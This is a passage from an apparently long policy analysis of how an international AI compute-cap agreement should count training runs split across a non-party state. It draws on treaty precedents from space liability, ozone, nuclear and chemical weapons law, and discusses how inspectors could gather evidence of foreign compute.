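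The Convention has a formula for dividing the cost of damage from a collision, but not from a joint launch. If satellites of two states collide and the wreckage harms a third state, Article IV divides the cost between the first two according to fault, or equally if the extent of each one's fault cannot be established. For 90 million dollars of damage, they would pay 60 and 30 million if fault were two to one, and 45 million each if its extent could not be established.

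In the running example, this approach would charge A with all 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and leave A and N to arrange any sharing of the charge. N's absence from the agreement would not reduce the charge. But A could not recover anything useful from N afterwards because N, unlike a party to the agreement, has no budget to give up.

Governments may find such a rule easier to accept for satellites than for AI. The Convention compensates victims of rare accidents, and some commentators, including Pedrazzi, think a state can owe compensation without having done anything wrong. Under a compute agreement, A would be accused of a breach. The sharing rules are also almost untested. When Pedrazzi wrote, only Canada had made a claim under the Convention. It asked the Soviet Union for about 6 million Canadian dollars after the satellite Cosmos 954 scattered radioactive fragments over Canadian territory in 1978.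 The Soviet Union paid about half in 1981 without expressly accepting liability, and no other launching state was asked to contribute.

Drafters should also be careful with the word "procures". Ishiyama and Kobata (2024), in *Toward the Clarification of the Concept of “State Which Procures the Launching”*, write that there is no established answer to whether a state is liable when a private company procures the launch. Pedrazzi describes the prevailing view, which treats a private launch as the home state's own, but some authors see a gap when a company launches from the high seas, outside any state's territory. A company that trains entirely in N would raise a similar difficulty, so a compute agreement that borrowed the word should mention companies expressly.

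### How the Montreal Protocol counts exports to non-parties

The *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* has a counting rule made for trade with non-parties. Each party has an annual limit on its consumption of the controlled chemicals, measured in tonnes and weighted by how much damage each chemical does to the ozone layer. The protocol defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so governments do not measure what factories and households use. Subtracting exports makes sense if the buyer is a party, because the same tonnes then appear as imports in the buyer's account. If the buyer is a non-party, no party counts those tonnes.

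Article 3(c), which the Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993) reproduces, closed this gap. From 1 January 1993, exports to non-parties "shall not be subtracted". Take a state that produces 100 tonnes, imports 10, and exports 30 to parties and 20 to non-parties. Its consumption is

100 + 10 − 30 − 20 = 60 before the change, and 100 + 10 − 30 = 80 after it.

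If the state's limit was 60 tonnes, it went from complying to exceeding the limit by a third, although its trade had not changed. To return to 60, it could either cut production by 20 tonnes or sell those 20 tonnes to parties instead. The rule therefore gave states a reason to trade with other parties. It did not count any tonnes twice, because non-parties have no account in which the same tonnes could appear.

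It is hard to tell how much the counting rule achieved by itself. The 1987 text barred only certain developing countries from exporting to non-parties, so industrialised states could continue exporting if they accepted the charge. But a 1990 amendment barred every state that accepted it from exporting the original chemicals to non-parties, starting on the same day as the counting rule.

In the running example, the trade goes in the other direction. A's company buys computing from N and receives the result, which is closer to an import, and the Protocol already counts imports in full. The equivalent formula for a compute budget would be

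charge = computing at home + computing bought abroad − computing done for other parties.

For A, this gives 0.8 + 1.6 − 0, or 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the same as counting by direction. Suppose data centres in A also do 0.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a company in party state B and 0.3 × 10²⁴ for a company in N. Computing in A rises to 1.6 × 10²⁴, and A's charge becomes 1.6 + 1.6 − 0.5, or 2.7 × 10²⁴. The formula charges B for its company's work and A for the work done for N's company, which a rule based only on direction would miss.

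The Protocol is a poor precedent for counting the computing inside a finished model, though. Its definition of a controlled substance excludes chemicals already contained in a manufactured product, so an imported refrigerator adds nothing to the importer's consumption. If a compute agreement copied that definition, A's company could train a model in N and bring it home without the computing being charged to A. The agreement should therefore charge A when its company directs the computing, rather than when a model crosses a border.

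The Protocol also lets parties share an allowance without double counting. Under Article 2(5), one party can transfer part of its permitted production to another, provided their combined production stays within their combined limits and both notify the secretariat. A and B could similarly give notice of how they divide their joint run, for example 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to A and 0.9 × 10²⁴ to B. N could not take part, because it has no limit to share.

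### The case for charging the whole run, and the objections

The main reason to charge A with the whole run is that the danger comes from the finished model. Scher and colleagues limit training compute only as a proxy for what a model can do, and the proxy works only if it includes all the compute used to train the model. Charging A with only the 0.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP performed on its territory would match a smaller model than the one the company built.

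The run's total compute is also easier to calculate than A's share of it, since the total depends only on the model's size and the amount of training text. To calculate A's share, an inspector needs reliable records from every site, including those in N.

Finally, no other state can be charged with the foreign share. If A is not charged with it, a company that does part of its training in N gets a larger limit than a competitor that does all its training at home.

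A's government can stop the computers in N from contributing to the shared model without controlling the data centre there, because it can order its company to shut down the merging program. A could more reasonably object that it lacks control if the company has built the run so that the nodes in N can continue alone. In that case, A should have to stop the company's part of the run and report the rest.

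A might also not know about the foreign share, and it seems harsh to charge a government with computing it had no chance to stop. The agreement can deal with this by treating the size of the run and A's blame as separate questions. The run is the same size whether or not A knew, so it is over the cap and must stop, but whether A is in breach could depend on how well it supervised the company. Companies can be expected to know about the foreign share. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell developers to estimate a model's total compute before the main training run, because they have to plan and allocate computers in advance. A could demand the same estimate from its companies, including every foreign site.

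A real partnership with N is harder to deal with. Suppose a public laboratory in N chooses half the training text, supplies the computers there and keeps a copy of the model for its own use. N was free to build this model alone, and a rule that charges A with the whole run treats N's project as if it were A's.

Under a cap, that is a weak defence, because A promised not to take part in runs of this size and its partner's freedom to do so does not release A. Under a budget, the objection is stronger, and charging A for half the run might seem fairer. But many companies would then look for a nominal partner in N, and inspectors could not visit the partner to find out how much it really decided. It would be simpler to allow shared charges only between parties, as the Montreal Protocol does with production. That rule would sometimes be unfair to A, but it would also give N a reason to join.

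The whole-run charge still needs a minimum level of involvement below which it does not apply. A firm in A that sells software to N's laboratory, or lends it two engineers, does not direct the laboratory's run. A ban on assisting oversized runs would suit that case better than charging A with all the computing.

If A is charged with the whole run, some companies might leave A altogether. That is a drawback, and a territorial rule would probably keep more headquarters in party states. But those headquarters could direct runs of any size in N, so keeping them would do little to serve the agreement's purpose.

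### When separate computations are one run

A company that must count its whole run has a reason to claim that the run was two separate runs. Arms control negotiators faced a similar problem in the 1970s, when the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes. The *PNE Treaty* (1976) capped a single explosion at 150 kilotons. Because engineers might fire several charges together, it also defined a "group explosion" as two or more explosions no more than five seconds apart, at points that could be joined by straight lines of no more than 40 kilometres each.

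Three 60-kiloton charges fired three seconds apart at neighbouring points would thus form a group of 180 kilotons, but if they were fired ten seconds apart they would be three separate explosions, each well under the cap. A group could exceed 150 kilotons in total only if the other side could identify each explosion and determine its yield, and no group could exceed 1,500 kilotons. Observers also had more to check as the total rose because, according to a U.S. State Department document, a large group offered better cover for a hidden extra charge.

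Time and distance would be bad tests of whether AI computations belong to one run, since the participants in Covenant-72B worked alone for 20 minutes between merges and could be anywhere with an internet connection. The treaty's rule for doubtful cases is more useful. It counted the charges in a group together unless the other side could measure each one. A compute agreement could likewise presume that computations that exchange parameters or updates are one run, unless the developer shows that they produced separate models.

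Some developers would not need to exchange anything between sites until the end of training. A's company could train one copy at home with 0.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and another in N with 1.6 × 10²⁴, average the two sets of weights once, and report two runs. But under the European Commission's guidelines, a non-binding interpretation of the EU AI Act, when a developer merges models or starts from existing weights, the compute used to produce all those weights counts towards the new model. The total would be 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP whether the sites trained at the same time or one after the other.

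Counting all the compute behind each model is right for a cap, but it would deduct the same operations from a budget more than once. Suppose a company trains a base model with 0.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and then adapts it for ten uses, at 0.05 × 10²⁴ each. Every finished model has a total of 0.95 × 10²⁴ and is under the cap. The ten totals add up to 9.5 × 10²⁴, although the chips performed only 1.4 × 10²⁴. A budget should deduct each operation once, when it is performed.

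Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model, raises the same question over a longer period. The MIRI draft's separate cap of 10²³ FLOP on post-training applies to each run, and its definitions do not provide for adding runs together. A company could pre-train a model in A with 0.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, then fine-tune it ten times in N with 0.09 × 10²⁴ FLOP each time. The total would be 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, with no single run over its cap. SB 53 avoids this by counting later fine-tuning toward the original run, as Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes.

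The European Commission treats further development as part of the same model if the provider does it or someone else does it on the provider's behalf. Other rules apply if an unconnected developer modifies the model. A compute agreement could sensibly make the same distinction. A company in A has directed the later training if it arranged the work and takes back the result, but not if an unconnected developer in N downloads its published model and trains it further for their own use.

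Synthetic text needs a more careful rule. The EU AI Act counts the compute used to generate it toward the training total, which closes the synthetic-text loophole in the running example. Under the European Commission's guidelines, this includes compute used for text that is later discarded. If a model writes 100 samples and the developer keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts.

But the European Commission does not count the compute used to generate synthetic data that anyone can obtain, because developers may be unable to distinguish that data from other public text. A's company could exploit this by having the text generated in N and publishing it before training begins, which would lower the count from 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to 0.9 × 10²⁴. A compute agreement should exclude the compute used to generate public text only if the developer did not produce the text or arrange for its production.

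Distillation, in which a new model learns from the outputs of a larger one, creates a wider gap. The European Commission does not count the larger model's training compute toward the new model's total. If A's company directed the larger model's training in N, a direction rule already covers that training as a separate run, so there is no need to count it again. If N's government trained the larger model, no party is responsible, and A's company could lawfully train on the outputs of a model that no one in A was allowed to build. Counting all of the larger model's compute toward the smaller one would be excessive, since hundreds of models may be trained on the outputs of one large model. A direct ban on training with the outputs of models above the cap would be clearer, though hard to enforce once those outputs spread across the internet.

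### What a clause would need

No draft or precedent supplies a complete counting clause, but their parts can be combined. A clause meant to cover the running example would need at least these elements:

1. A cap that applies to the total computing behind each model, wherever it took place. If the agreement also sets national budgets, it should state separately that each operation reduces a budget once.
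2. A definition of a run that includes merged and inherited weights, later training by or on behalf of the same developer, and synthetic text that the developer produced or ordered.
3. A duty on each party not to conduct, direct or procure any part of a run above the cap, and to prevent its companies from doing so. "Direct" should cover choosing the model and data, controlling the merges, and arranging to receive the weights.
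4. A duty on each party not to host any part of such a run, even if the developer comes from a non-party state.
5. No deduction for work done in a non-party state or for a partner there. If two parties take part, each answers for the whole run under the cap. Under a budget they divide the charge by notified agreement, or equally if they have none.
6. A declaration before training starts that lists every site and gives the expected total. The European Commission accepts estimates with a margin of error of 30 per cent, but under a strict cap the upper end should count. A developer with that margin could then declare no more than about 0.77 × 10²⁴ FLOP, since 30 per cent more would reach the limit.
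7. A presumption that computations which share weights, updates or privately made training text belong to one run, with the burden on the developer to show otherwise.
8. A condition on foreign sites, even for runs below the cap. In the 1976 treaty, each side promised not to carry out or assist a peaceful explosion in another state unless that state accepted observers. A could likewise promise that its companies will use computers in N for any run large enough to require monitoring only if N admits the agreement's inspectors.

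## What evidence would show that computers in another state belonged to the run?

Inspectors working under a compute agreement would have no right to enter a data centre in N, which never agreed to admit them. They could inspect the part of the run in A, question the company and its staff, and watch N from a distance. To count all 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP against A, they would have to show that computers in N did about two-thirds of the work, that this work went into the company's model, and that the company directed it.

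Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that most technical methods for verifying AI agreements needed years of research, but that physical access to data centres could often replace them. Inspectors would have no such access in N.

### What inspectors can learn in the directing state

Compute accounting compares the work a site's chips could have done with the work its operator declared. It would probably find nothing wrong here, because the chips in A performed 0.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the company declared the same amount.

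Compute accounts balance only roughly, because no meter counts operations. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) shows that very different workloads can draw identical power. A power record therefore gives only a range for the work done, from the declared amount to that amount plus the largest extra load the readings cannot rule out. Baker, Kulp and colleagues say in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that chips may work at anything from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent of their maximum rate. If the site in state A logged 228,000 chip-hours (95 H100s for 100 days) and its chips ran a quarter faster than the company stated, they could have performed 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the agreement's entire limit.

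The model is a better source of evidence than the chips, because the work done in N has changed its weights. Inspectors would ask for the training code, the training text and the checkpoints, which are copies of the model that developers save at intervals.

Baker and colleagues suggest checking that the code has the structure of ordinary training, in which every change to the weights comes from gradients on declared text:

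Wᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢ + u(g₁, …, gᵢ)

Here Wᵢ is the weights at step i, gᵢ is the gradient calculated from the text used at that step, and u is the update rule. A merge with nodes in N does not fit this pattern, because part of the change in the weights comes from text that no computer in A processed.

Baker and colleagues also suggest that developers trace a random sample of their text to its origin. For synthetic text, the developer would hand over the program that generated it. In the version of the example where most of the foreign FLOP are used to generate synthetic text, the program would lead to the older model and the computers it ran on.

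Updates from N must also enter the site. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a device placed where a data centre connects to the outside world. The device computes a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of all data passing in or out. Inspectors receive only the hashes, but they can later require the operator to send the original data to a secure facility for checking.

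If the company compressed its updates as heavily as the Covenant-72B team did, each foreign node would send nearly 3 gigabytes at every merge. A company that had declared a run at a single site would have to explain these transfers. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random challenges would expose false records with 96 per cent probability, even if only one record in a thousand were false. The device they propose is still a design, though they expect a small team could build a demonstration version in a few months.

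### Testing a declared total of 0.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP

A declared total of 0.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP means that the model trained on 1.33 trillion tokens. The company would have to supply a training history (the checkpoints and the text used between them) showing that training on that much text turned the starting weights into the finished model.

A complete history would include the text processed in N and total 4 trillion tokens, which implies 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The chips in A account for 0.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so other computers must have done the remaining 1.6 × 10²⁴.

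If the history contains only the text processed in A, inspectors can check it by loading a checkpoint, repeating the declared steps and comparing the result with the next checkpoint. In the example of the parameter that started at 5.0, the home node moved it to 4.6 and the foreign node moved it to 4.4. The rerun gives 4.6, but the checkpoint after the merge contains 4.5. Similar gaps would appear across the model at every merge, and training on the declared text could not produce them.

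Inspectors need to rerun only a sample. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, put the chance of catching a fabricated segment at no less than

1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

where s is the fabricated share of the history and k is the number of segments that inspectors draw at random after the company has committed itself to its records. The same arithmetic applies to unexplained merges. If one segment in ten contains a merge, 30 draws will include at least one with 96 per cent probability, and 44 draws with 99 per cent. For histories with only a few breaks, Baker and colleagues prefer cheap tests on every segment, since a random sample would probably miss them.

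A cruder test is to measure how well the finished model predicts text. A model trained on 4 trillion tokens should do better than one of the same size trained on 1.33 trillion. But Baker and colleagues warn that such trends are imprecise, and the company could credit the improvement to better training text.

### How far to trust these tests today

Nobody has shown that the rerunning test works on a model as large as the one in the example. Nguyen and colleagues tried their method on models of 100,000 to 500,000 parameters, which are at most 1/200,000 of that size. The method rejected at most 4.4 per cent of honest runs and caught most of the false ones, mainly by rerunning segments. The verifier also had to train a reference model, which brought the total compute to between 1.5 and 2.3 times that of a retraining. For the home share alone, that would be 1.2 to 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than the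 agreement allows for any run. Inspectors would have to rely on rerunning segments, which takes far less compute. Nguyen and colleagues also note that researchers have forged earlier types of training log with less compute than honest training takes.

A record made during training would be harder to forge. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a program that signs a fingerprint of the weights and text at every update and replays about 1 per cent of the updates as a check. The program slowed training by at most 19 per cent on models of up to 2 billion parameters, and it detected undeclared text almost every time the amount was large enough to matter.

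That result applies to the example because, seen from A, the work in N amounts to extra training on text missing from the record. Older statistical checks look for signs that each checkpoint has learned the declared text. Liu and Sharma found that these checks could not reliably detect additions, because the signs are present whether or not the model has also learned from other text. Their own method assumes that the developer cannot tamper with the signing program, which is a strong assumption if A's government is helping the company.

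The company could prove cryptographically that a stated procedure produced the model, which would require less trust. But *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes this as substantially harder for training than for inference, because training is long and often involves randomness, and each step depends on the one before.

The whole example run needs fewer than 300 H100s for 100 days, which is also small by the standards of this research. Baker and colleagues consider only activities that occupy thousands of chips for months. They caution that sampling-based methods may not distinguish small violations from statistical noise.

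Even a flawless rerun would show only that training had taken place somewhere else. A gap at a merge doesn't show which country the update came from or how many FLOP went into it. The merging program's logs would record both, since the nodes report their steps and tokens to it. If the logs are missing or doubtful, inspectors need evidence from outside the data centre.

### Registers, payments, witnesses and satellites

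The data centre in N may be easy to find, since its business is lawful there and the operator may well advertise. But as Rahman (2026) points out in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, a regulator may find a node and still be unable to prove that it belongs to a larger run.

A chip register records who holds each chip and where it goes. No complete register exists, but Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to smaller or unknown owners. The foreign share in the example needs about 190 H100s, fewer than one chip in 100,000. A register could show that the data centre had enough chips, but not who rented them.

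Payment records would link the computers in N to the run. The foreign share takes 456,000 chip-hours, which would cost about $900,000 at an assumed price of $2 an hour. Inspectors could convert the hours on the invoice into FLOP and get roughly 1.6 × 10²⁴, the amount missing from the training history. A match between these two independent sources would be strong evidence that the work in N went into the model. The company keeps its accounts in A, where courts can order it and its bank to produce them. Rahman expects investigators to easily detect private firms in market economies spending millions to billions of dollars on hardware, but a rental bill of this size would attract less attention.

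People can provide information that accounts lack, such as who decided to use N and why. Rahman rates whistleblower programmes as highly effective against private developers but weak against states, partly because one state's programme cannot easily reach insiders in another state's operation. In the example, the engineers who designed the run work in A, where the agreement could require legal protection and rewards for them. Rahman models such a programme on one in US securities law that pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalty.

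Satellites are the only physical detection method Koopmanschap and Barten compare that needs no cooperation from the observed state. Aerial photography requires access to N's airspace, and power records require help from its utilities. Satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, mainly by their cooling equipment. That threshold comes from a single analysis, in which an image classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed the four smaller ones in the sample. A data centre with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary-looking air conditioning. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out that even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could escape notice if its owner conceals it.

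The foreign share could run at a site far smaller than satellites can reliably find. A site of 10,000 H100s could complete that share in about two days. Satellite images of such a site would prove that N had the capacity, but they couldn't show whose model the site trained.

### Who must prove that it was one run?

In international courts, the state that alleges a fact normally has to prove it. So the other parties would have to prove the link to N, unless the agreement put the burden on A.

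In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice made it easier for Britain to prove its claim against Albania but left the burden of proof on Britain. Two British destroyers had struck mines in Albanian waters in October 1946, and more than forty sailors died. Britain could not show who had laid the mines, and the court never established it. The court held that Albania's exclusive control of its territory did not by itself prove that Albania knew of the mines. But because that control made direct proof hard to obtain, the court allowed Britain "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence", provided that the inferences left no room for reasonable doubt. Albania had kept a close watch on the channel, and experts found that its lookouts should have noticed the minelaying. The court concluded that Albania must have known of the mines and should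 have warned the ships.

In the running example, N controls the territory and A is the accused. *Corfu Channel* does not fit this case well, because A is not the state blocking the proof and cannot order N to open a building. A court would have little reason to hold N's silence against A.

But the merging program, its logs, the rental contract and the engineers are all in A. If A refused to produce them, the reasoning in *Corfu Channel* would apply to A directly. The other parties could also use the judgment to support a narrower claim. The court held Albania responsible because it knew about the mines in its waters and failed to warn ships, though nobody had proved who laid them. Similarly, a court could find that A must have known of the foreign nodes and failed to control its company, even if the exact number of FLOP in N remained uncertain.

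The court has been cautious about drawing inferences from withheld documents. In Bosnia's genocide case, Serbia produced defence council records with passages blacked out. The court did not order Serbia to supply unredacted copies, and observed that Bosnia had extensive other evidence. Parties to a compute agreement would do better to specify in the text that missing training records count against the state that should have kept them.

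*Corfu Channel* also limits how the other parties may collect evidence. Three weeks after the explosions, the British navy swept the channel without Albania's consent, partly to secure the mines as proof. The court held that this violated Albania's sovereignty. By the same reasoning, inspectors could not enter the data centre in N without N's consent, however strong their suspicions.

How strong the evidence must be depends on the charge and on who is judging. In the genocide case, the court required "fully conclusive" evidence for charges of exceptional gravity. An oversized training run is a less serious charge, but checkpoints and invoices might not meet even a somewhat lower standard. Treaty bodies can accept weaker evidence. In 2020, investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) found "reasonable grounds to believe" that Syrian government forces were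 responsible for attacks in March 2017. Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) describes this as the first time the organisation's secretariat formally charged a member state.

A compute agreement could use that lower standard for demanding records or pausing a run, and a higher one for declaring A in breach. A pause is easy to reverse if the suspicion proves wrong, and waiting for conclusive evidence could give the company time to finish the model.

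Baker and colleagues suggest another way of assigning blame. A cloud provider or host government usually learns of a violation before international inspectors do, so the agreement could require both to report it and treat their silence as a sign of complicity. This would work well between party states, but N and its data centre have no duty to report, so their silence would not be evidence of complicity. A's silence would be evidence only if the agreement also required A to stay informed about its companies' foreign sites.

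### Alleged chemical attacks outside the treaty

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a procedure for investigating events in places where its inspectors have no rights. If an alleged use of chemical weapons involves a state outside the convention, or territory that no member state controls, the OPCW must cooperate closely with the UN Secretary-General and, on request, put its resources at the Secretary-General's disposal (*Annex on Implementation and Verification*, Part XI, paragraph 27). The investigation then takes place under a separate UN mechanism, which the International Peace Institute (2017) traces to a 1987 General Assembly resolution.

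The Secretary-General used this mechanism in Syria in 2013. Syria had requested an investigation in March, after an attack near Aleppo, but negotiations over access lasted months, and inspectors did not reach Damascus until 18 August. Three days later, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit the suburb of Ghouta, and the team visited the area the following week with the government's consent. In September the team reported clear and convincing evidence that sarin had been used, but its mandate did not include determining who had used it. Syria was not yet a party at the time of the Ghouta attack. It deposited its instrument of accession on 14 September and became a party on 14 October, according to the OPCW (2023).

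The procedure would help much less with a training run. Syria had already joined the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of chemical weapons in war, whereas N has no duty to limit training. The inspectors in Ghouta could test soil, rocket fragments and the blood of survivors, but the evidence of a training run is in records that the operator controls. Even with intense international pressure on Syria, the inspectors needed the government's permission. The parties to a compute agreement could ask the Secretary-General to seek access to N, but they should not depend on getting it.

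### A duty to declare and open foreign nodes

A has more power over its company than the Secretary-General would have over N. A could use that power to require the company to list its foreign sites before training and to use only those that admit inspectors. A should also require full records of the work at each site. Suppliers of nuclear material already attach similar inspection conditions to some exports.

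Under this duty, one invoice from a site the company never declared could be enough to show that it broke the declaration rule, even if nobody could reconstruct the total FLOP. Without the duty, the other parties must establish the size of the run and show that the nodes in N contributed to it. To make the company's violation count against A as well, the agreement should oblige A to collect the declarations, check them against company accounts and pass them to the inspectorate.

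Inspectors could also check much of the foreign work without leaving A. If the company copies each foreign node's checkpoints, text and processing order to a secure site in A, inspectors can rerun samples there. The company could keep only selected segments, because each checkpoint would include the data needed to resume training and so take up more space than the weights alone. A visit to N would still help inspectors count the chips and confirm that the records came from them.

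N could refuse to admit inspectors, or pass a law forbidding its data centres to hand over records. A could not override either, but it could forbid its company to use computers in N. The duty to provide access should therefore be a condition of using the site. If A only had to make its best efforts to obtain access, a company that wanted to avoid inspection would have a reason to choose the least cooperative host states.

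The burden would fall mainly on honest companies, but applying the duty only to runs above the agreement's reporting threshold would spare most of them. The duty would not expose a company that kept its foreign site entirely secret, and inspectors would then have to rely on checkpoints, payments and witnesses. But once they had found a discrepancy, the company could no longer answer that its business in N was none of their concern. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear nonproliferation practice can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a real violation, and that an agreement can also make the refusal itself a violation. For a run that is partly in N, the agreement should do both, because A's company may hold the only records that inspectors can lawfully reach.

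## How did nonproliferation regimes restrict transfers to states outside them?

Since inspectors can't enter a non-party state N without its consent, the parties might try to keep the equipment for large training runs from reaching it. Older regimes restricted trade with non-parties in chemicals, nuclear material and substances that damage the ozone layer, mainly to stop non-parties from making their own weapons or controlled substances. Except in one clause of the Chemical Weapons Convention, stopping parties from doing their own work in a non-party state was at most a side effect.

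### Three lists of chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts the chemicals it monitors into three Schedules. Schedule 1 contains chemical weapons such as sarin and mustard gas, and a few other substances with hardly any peaceful use. The Verification Annex, published by the OPCW, allows a party to send these chemicals only to another party, and only for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection against chemical weapons. Both governments must notify the OPCW at least 30 days ahead, and the recipient may not pass the chemical on to a third state, even one that belongs to the Convention. Notice at the time of transfer is enough for medical samples of up to 5 milligrams of saxitoxin, a shellfish poison.

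Schedule 2 of the Chemical Weapons Convention covers chemicals that can help to make weapons but also have some commercial uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is an ingredient of both mustard gas and water-based inks, as OPCW's *Controlled Chemicals* explains. Parties may not send these chemicals to non-parties or receive them from non-parties. This ban took effect on 29 April 2000, three years after the Convention entered into force, which gave governments time to join first. According to the U.S. government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production*, the ban was meant to keep useful ingredients away from non-parties and to make them want to join so that they could go on trading.

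The ban has exceptions for weak mixtures and retail goods. OPCW's *Implementation of Restrictions on Transfers of Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 Chemicals* (2000) exempts products with 10 per cent or less of most Schedule 2 chemicals, and 1 per cent or less of the more toxic ones. Ten tonnes of ink with 8 per cent thiodiglycol (800 kilograms of the chemical) may therefore go to a non-party, but a single drum of a 12 per cent mixture may not. The exemption has no limit on quantity, so it relies on the chemical being hard to extract from the mixture.

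Schedule 3 chemicals are too common for a ban to be practical. Phosgene was a weapon in the First World War and is now a raw material for plastics, and triethanolamine is an ingredient of shampoo. A party may sell them to a non-party if it obtains an end-use certificate, which is a promise that the buyer will use the chemical only for permitted purposes and will not pass it on. The certificate also states the quantity, the use, and the user's name and address. The parties decided in OPCW's *End-Use Certificates for Transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 Chemicals* (1998) that the importing state's government, not the buyer, must issue the certificate. OPCW's *Provisions on Transfers of Schedule 3 Chemicals to States Not Party* (2001) waives the certificate for retail goods and for products containing 30 per cent or less of the chemical.

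A certificate records a government's promise, but the Convention gives inspectors no right to check inside a non-party whether the promise is kept. Exporting governments can be stricter. Under the US regulations in eCFR's *Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC or Convention)*, an exporter without a certificate needs a licence to send Schedule 3 chemicals to a non-party, and officials will generally refuse it. The regulations also require a US licence to re-export American Schedule 3 chemicals from one non-party to another. Re-exports from a party don't need one, presumably because that party must itself ask for a certificate.

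### From single nuclear items to whole programmes

The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) recognises five nuclear-weapon states. It forbids its other members to acquire nuclear weapons and requires them to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. Under these safeguards, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses accounts, seals, cameras and visits to check that nobody diverts material to weapons.

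States outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty are not bound by it, so Article III(2) restricts their suppliers. It forbids parties to provide nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process or produce it, to any non-nuclear-weapon state unless the material is under safeguards. The Zangger Committee, a group of exporting governments, turned this rule into conditions of sale. According to the United Nations (2000), a buyer outside the treaty had to keep the material out of nuclear explosives, accept IAEA safeguards on what it received, and observe limits on re-export.

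These safeguards applied item by item. If a non-party imported a reactor, safeguards covered the reactor, its fuel and the plutonium that formed in the fuel. The agency's rules, reprinted in IAEA (2026), keep safeguards on that plutonium and on anything substituted for it. But inspectors had no access to a second reactor that the state had built next door and fuelled with its own uranium. Israel admitted inspectors to a small research reactor at Soreq but not to its much larger one at Dimona. India and Pakistan also had both inspected and uninspected plants.

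India's first nuclear test, in 1974, exposed a further weakness. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied in the 1950s, with heavy water from the United States, in return for a promise of peaceful use but without IAEA inspections. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), whose guidelines are political commitments rather than a treaty. In 1992 its members greatly strengthened their conditions by requiring any non-nuclear-weapon state that wanted to buy reactors, fuel or similar items to accept safeguards on all its nuclear activities, including those that used nothing imported.

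An item-by-item rule would open only the data centre in N that received new equipment to inspection. A rule like that of 1992 would open every large data centre in the country, so N would no longer benefit from keeping imported equipment for declared work and using older equipment for the rest.

The 1992 condition covered only agreements made after 3 April 1992, or after a supplier adopted the policy if that was later. Russia later built two reactors at Kudankulam in southern India under a 1988 agreement. China joined the NSG in 2004 and then supplied two more reactors to Pakistan's Chashma site, arguing that an earlier agreement covered them. Several other members doubted this, but the group had no court to settle the point.

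### An exception for India, and inspections in Taiwan

India never joined the NPT, and under the 1992 condition it could not make new purchases from members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). *NSG Waiver for India* (Srivastava, 2008) reports that the group, which then had 45 members, exempted India on 6 September 2008. The United States proposed the exemption, and the members adopted it by consensus, according to the group's *NSG Public Statement* (2008).

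*India NSG Exemption* (2008) lists what India undertook in return for the exemption, including separating its civilian plants from its military ones, concluding a safeguards agreement with the IAEA for the civilian plants, and not exporting the technology for enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel. India's separation plan would open 14 of its 22 reactors to inspection, but not the other eight or the weapons programme.

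WILPF, a women's peace organisation, objected that the agreement did nothing to limit India's production of weapons material, and pointed out that NPT members had agreed in 1995 to make new supply conditional on safeguards covering all of a recipient's nuclear activities. The objection has force because India obtained much of the trade that had been a reward for membership without giving up its weapons. But inspectors gained access to plants they could not have visited before. If suppliers of computing equipment made a similar bargain with a large non-party, they could gain access to its civilian data centres, but A's company might still be able to rent computers in data centres the bargain did not cover.

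Taiwan's case is more encouraging. Its government ratified the NPT in 1970 but lost its place in the IAEA in 1971, when the agency recognised the government in Beijing as China's representative. Inspections continued under an agreement between the agency, the United States and Taiwan, and the IAEA still applies safeguards to all of Taiwan's nuclear material. Taiwan had reason to cooperate because it depended on the United States for reactors and fuel. But inspections were not enough on their own. In 1988, after a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist defected with evidence of weapons research, the United States pressed Taiwan to shut down its largest research reactor.

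A host state that was unwilling to sign a compute agreement, or that other governments refused to recognise, could likewise admit the agreement's inspectors without joining. The chemical regime has no such arrangement. Taiwan can't join the Convention, and the ban on Schedule 2 trade applies to it as it does to any other non-member. The US regulations exempt Taiwan and Israel from a licence requirement for certain chemical technology, but not from the bans on the chemicals themselves.

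### The ozone treaty's trade bans

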